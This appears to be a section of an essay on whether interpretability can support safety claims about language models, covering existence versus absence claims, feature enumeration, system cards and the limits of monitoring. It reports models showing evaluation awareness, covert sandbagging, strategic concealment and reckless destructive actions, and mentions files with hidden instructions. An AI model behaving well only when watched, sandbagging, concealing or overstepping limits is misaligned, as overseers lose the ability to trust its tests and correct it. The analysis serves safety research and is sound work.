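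A game could measure how much investigators' success depends on already knowing about an algorithm. The organisers would plant some algorithms that the investigators have read about and others that they haven't, matched as closely as possible for size and difficulty. In early 2023, the coset algorithm would have been a good candidate for the second group. If investigators missed the unfamiliar algorithms much more often, then games with familiar behaviours greatly understate how often investigators miss mechanisms they haven't thought of.

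## What do unconceived alternatives mean for claims that a system is safe?

Unconceived alternatives weaken some safety claims much more than others. An investigator who misses one of a model's mechanisms can still be right about the mechanisms she found. But if she also reports that the model contains nothing dangerous, the mechanism she missed may make that report false.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

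"This mechanism produces this behaviour" is an existence claim, and "nothing in this model produces that behaviour" is an absence claim. If $M$ is the set of all mechanisms in a model, and $B(m)$ means that mechanism $m$ can produce the behaviour, the two claims are

$$\exists\, m \in M : B(m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\, m \in M : \neg B(m).$$

One example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but showing that no such mechanism exists requires ruling out everything in $M$. Researchers can check only the mechanisms they have hypotheses about. If they check a set $H$ and find that nothing in it produces the behaviour, they must still assume that $H$ contains everything in $M$ to conclude that nothing in the model does. No experiment on the members of $H$ can establish that assumption.

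Existence claims can be wrong too. H1, an existence claim about the adding network, was false if the network followed H3. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out how much each kind of evidence supports, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal but may not compute it. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the change affects refusal under the conditions she tested. She still can't conclude that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

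The word "the" adds an absence claim to the existence claim, because it implies that nothing else in the model controls refusal. Without that word, the finding is much less likely to be overturned, since this change will still have made the model refuse these prompts, whatever alternative somebody formulates later.

Showing that a model never produces a certain output is sometimes easier than showing that it lacks a certain mechanism, because researchers can list the possible inputs even when they can't list the possible explanations. Compact proofs, for example, can support claims about outputs, though nobody has a useful one for a whole language model.

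### Can developers list every feature?

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic's researchers proposed a direct way to support claims that something is absent from a model. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. If they could list all of its features, they could make statements about every basic unit of its computation, which would be a large step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. A complete list would also help with "unknown unknowns", safety problems nobody has thought to look for.

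The obstacle they studied is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, and examining every neuron would cover every feature. The researchers could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalizing activations during training, but this reduced performance. They expected the reduction to be large for language models, which store information about many things that come up less than once in a million words.

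The other main option is to leave the model unchanged and find its features afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do. The researchers warned that it is then no longer easy to know how many features to look for. They thought the number for a large model might have to be a thousand or more times its number of neurons.

Nobody has come close to listing all the concepts in a model. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, in which case those features covered about 3% of them at most. Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding features, has also faded. In *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said his team had more or less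 given up on them.

There may be no definite number of features to list, because longer lists divide features differently and still tend to miss rare ones. Someone must also label every feature correctly. If 99.99% of the labels on 30 million features were right, 3,000 would be wrong. A harmful behaviour also might not have a feature of its own. For example, a model could copy itself to another computer using ordinary features for files, passwords and network addresses. A reviewer would therefore have to consider combinations of features, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs.

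The 2022 proposal was right about what it takes to claim that something is absent from a model, and it presented a complete list only as a significant step. But a list of directions would still leave out any computation that isn't a sum of directions, and nobody could label the entries for concepts humans don't have.

### How much assurance can one explanation give?

Without a complete list, a developer might rely on an explanation that has passed its tests. Suppose that researchers have explained how a model decides whether to follow an instruction, and that the model will behave safely in 99.9% of conversations if the explanation is true. They give the explanation a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.9. They know nothing about how the model behaves if the explanation is false. If $s$ is the share of conversations that would be safe in that case, then

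$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1\,s = 0.8991 + 0.1\,s .$$

| Assumed value of *s* | Probability that a conversation is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.9% |
| 0.95 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

The overall probability that the model is safe is therefore between 89.9% and 99.9%. The width of this range always equals the credence that the explanation is false. A developer who reports only the 99.9% figure is assuming that the model would be just as safe if the explanation were wrong.

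More testing may not narrow the gap. Suppose the remaining credence of 0.10 consists of 0.04 for known rivals and 0.06 for unformulated alternatives. A new experiment refutes every known rival, but both the explanation and the unformulated alternatives predicted its result. The credence in the explanation rises to 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94, and the lower limit rises to 93.7%. Repeating this kind of experiment would not raise either figure further, because no known rivals remain.

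An experiment helps more if unformulated alternatives would probably have failed it. If the result had a probability of only 0.5 under the catch-all, the credence would rise to 0.97. Ten experiments of the same kind would not settle the matter, because an alternative that survives the first is likely to survive the other nine. Researchers do better to vary the experiments, though they still can't calculate how much this helps.

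Ordinary behavioural tests can raise the lower limit without any explanation of how the model works. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of such conversations, whatever mechanism it uses. This makes values of $s$ near 0 very unlikely for everyday use. But the result applies only to conversations like the ones in the sample, and developers want an explanation mostly to predict what the model will do in other situations.

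Even the lowest figure means there is a 10% chance that the explanation is false and every conversation is unsafe, not that one conversation in ten would go wrong. Serving more users doesn't average out this risk, because every copy of the model has the same mechanism.

### Why rivals that agree in tests can diverge in deployment

Two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested input but different predictions for rare or new ones. Suppose they differ on one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including such an input. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, such inputs will come up about a thousand times.

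Lee and colleagues describe a real example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Language models did well on popular datasets, and researchers could easily have concluded that the models were comparing the two sentences. But the datasets contained accidental clues that often let models give the right answer after seeing only one sentence. Wherever these clues are present, a model that compares the sentences would give the same answers as a model that looks for clues in just one. Lee and colleagues note that people often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition.

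Deployment also differs from testing in ways that make a divergence more likely. Some users look for inputs that defeat a safeguard, so a one-in-a-million case may come up far more often than it would by chance. A model may also detect when someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results on the tests it detects will match those of a model that always behaves well.

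This is now a practical problem for developers. The research group Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in 2026 and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

### One model, many statements to a regulator

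Even without new inputs, two competent analysts can reach different explanations of the same model. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined whether a circuit could serve as part of this documentation. If it could, two analysts who used the same tool with different but defensible settings should file compatible statements.

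Mahale used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to remove the connections outside it, how to score the result and how strict to be about circuit size. Every option came from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed on this task, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the required standard, and the other 8,279 produced none.

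A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly arises and how widely it is spread. The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, contradicted this: it was that the behaviour came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

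| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| The model, the task and the software | 73.2% |
| Also the method of removing connections | 70.1% |
| Also the scoring method, but not the method of removing connections | 59.4% |
| Also the circuit size, but neither method | 27.5% |
| The same circuit size, but with random circuits | 42.3% |

The headline figure overstates the disagreement because it compares circuits of 10 connections with circuits of 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement falls to 27.5%, lower than the 42.3% for random circuits, so the searches do better than random selection. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always gave the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so the agreement provides no information about the model.

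The circuits might be different descriptions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. To test this, Mahale checked whether the circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed about 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance given their separate accuracies. This is some evidence against a single mechanism, but it would be stronger if all the circuits worked well. Circuits of the least accurate sizes picked the right name only about half the time, and a careful analyst would probably have rejected them.

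Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a claim only if a large enough share of defensible settings produces it. The loosest standard in the study requires 80%, about twice the share that produced the most common statement. This rule would expose claims that depend on an analyst's preferences, but it measures agreement rather than truth. If a regulator fixed every setting, all analysts would file the same statement, and that statement could still be false, because the approved method might be unable to express the right explanation.

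The study covers one old model and one task, and Mahale doesn't claim the result holds for larger models. The statements also reflect Mahale's own interpretation of what the law requires. Even in a simpler version with only two possible statements, meant for a person affected by a decision, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs.

### Interpretability in developers' system cards

Developers already use evidence from inside their models when they decide whether to release them. They report it in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Most of the claims they base on this evidence are more modest than a general statement about how the model works.

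In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, meaning its tendency to treat a scenario as a test. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations or subtracts it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones. If a model behaves worse after such a change, the developer has found a problem that the ordinary test would have hidden. If it behaves just as well, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the direction captured everything in the model that responds to signs of a test.

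For Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined the model's internal activity while it was misbehaving. They used sparse autoencoder features, "emotion vectors" (directions associated with particular emotions) and tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Peiris (2026) shows that two hypotheses fit the published results. One is that the emotion vectors track something that functions as an emotion and drives the behaviour. The other is that the model represents its situation in a much richer way, and the vectors show only how that representation looks when measured in terms of human emotions.

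The difference could affect safety. Developers could monitor the emotion vectors for warnings if the vectors track the cause of misbehaviour, but a dangerous situation might not register as any human emotion if they show only a projection of something richer. Because somebody wrote down the rival hypothesis, it can be tested. Peiris suggests applying the vectors to the episodes in which the model strategically concealed something, since Anthropic had not reported both kinds of evidence for the most important episodes.

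Later cards contain both existence and absence claims. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is an existence claim about particular episodes. Other researchers could dispute the word "aware", but finding further mechanisms elsewhere in the model would not refute the claim.

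In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Strictly, this describes what the assessment found, using behavioural tests as well as interpretability. To conclude that the model has no such properties, a reader must also assume that the assessment would have found them. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after it had disclosed several incidents. This was sensible, because an unexpected incident is evidence about what earlier assessments could miss.

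OpenAI relies less on explaining mechanisms. *Path to Astra* describes classifiers, added with GPT-5.6, that use a model's activations to detect people using the model for cyberattacks. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

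However, OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests can show. It concedes that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging by Astra. None of these statements from either company proves that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and OpenAI's concession is an unusually plain admission that a clean test result would not prove it either.

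### How much should developers rely on interpretability?

Amodei argues that developers need interpretability to test models because behaviour is poor evidence about deception. A deceptive model would behave well whenever it expected someone to check. He compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He says developers need something like a brain scan that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. In 2025, he expected researchers to have a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

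This goal doesn't require a complete list of hypotheses. A scan that finds 90% of problems would be extremely useful, just as a medical scan is. But doctors know how often their scans miss a disease because they can compare the results with later surgery and patients' outcomes. Researchers mostly have to rely on auditing games, which can't show how often a scan misses problems nobody has thought of. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still thought it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

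Nanda once agreed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argues against this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks interpretability's flaws are equally serious. Its tools miss things, nobody has the right answers to check their results against, and proving that a model has no circuit for deception seems extremely hard. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned. His pessimism is about superintelligent systems in particular, and he admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

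Nanda tentatively suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even if an explanation implied perfectly safe behaviour, researchers would need to be 99.9% confident in it to guarantee this figure from the explanation alone. Well-tested accounts of very small networks have changed quickly, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence for a large model today.

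Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Even an imperfect layer helps if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose every layer misses 20% of dangerous acts. If the misses are independent, two layers together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. But suppose half of each layer's misses are acts of a kind nobody has conceived, which every layer misses, and only the other half are independent. Two layers then miss 11% and three miss 10.1%, and adding more such layers would never bring the figure below 10%.

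Some protections don't have this weakness because they don't depend on recognizing the threat. A model without internet access can't send stolen files over the internet, whatever its reasons for trying. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one commenter points out that research on controlling untrusted AI relies mainly on limiting what the AI can do.

Another commenter suggests a way around the completeness problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any circuit for deception, without needing to know what the rest contained. This would work best if they ran the high-level algorithm as an ordinary program. If the original network followed H3 and they ran H1 instead, the new program would follow H1, so it would not matter that H1 was false of the network.

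Nobody understands nearly enough of a language model to do this. According to a reply to the comment, the best explanations account for 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they cover. Nanda adds that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can include things that researchers don't understand, for example in the exact strengths of its features. Running such a reconstruction would lack the advantage of running a program that people had written and understood.

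Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team judges its methods by whether they help with measurable safety-related tasks, rather than aiming for a nearly complete understanding of a model. It thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. Its aim is "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important code, the team wants to find out whether the model was scheming or merely confused, not to prove that it would never scheme.

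This is a sensible response to the difference between existence and absence claims, because it directs researchers towards questions they can answer. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the more people optimize for a measurable task, the further it tends to drift from the goal it stands for. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that success on such a task doesn't by itself show when the method will work elsewhere, and they want researchers to state the assumptions under which it should. A developer may for now need only a method that predicts and controls behaviour on today's models, but she would also like to know when it is about to stop working.

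That is the best argument for continuing the more ambitious effort to reverse engineer whole networks. As the 2022 proposal pointed out, useful statements about safety need explanations that hold outside the situations in which researchers developed them. Lee and colleagues add that a good enough explanation could predict failures before anyone observes them. The effort may never fully explain a large model, but partial success could still give other researchers more hypotheses to test, as the work on small networks did with cosets.

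### Uses that do not need a complete list

Many uses of interpretability remain worthwhile even if important explanations are missing.

| Use | What it has to achieve | Does it need every hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known kind of misuse | Catch a useful share of cases at low cost | No |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | Reveal behaviour that the model hides in tests | No |
| Comparing a model before and after training | Find some of what the training changed | No |
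| Suggesting hypotheses for other tests | Produce some that turn out to be right | No |
| Explaining one harmful act | Show that one explanation fits better than its serious rivals | Only the serious rivals for that act |
| Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception | Miss nothing | Yes |

For the uses in the top four rows, failing to think of a hypothesis means missing an opportunity. A classifier that detects 80% of attempted cyberattacks is useful even if nobody can explain exactly what it responds to, as long as its developers keep measuring how often it fails. The same classifier would become dangerous if they removed other safeguards because it raised no alarms.

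Explaining a single act is harder, because overlooking a possible explanation can lead investigators to blame or clear a model wrongly. "Scheming or confused" covers only two hypotheses. A model might also insert a security flaw because it copied bad code from its training data, or because a file it was reading contained hidden instructions. An investigator who had considered only confusion and scheming might find no sign of confusion and conclude that the model was scheming. But she has much less to search than if she were studying the whole model. She has a record of what the model read and did, and can rerun the episode with one thing changed at a time, such as the suspicious file.
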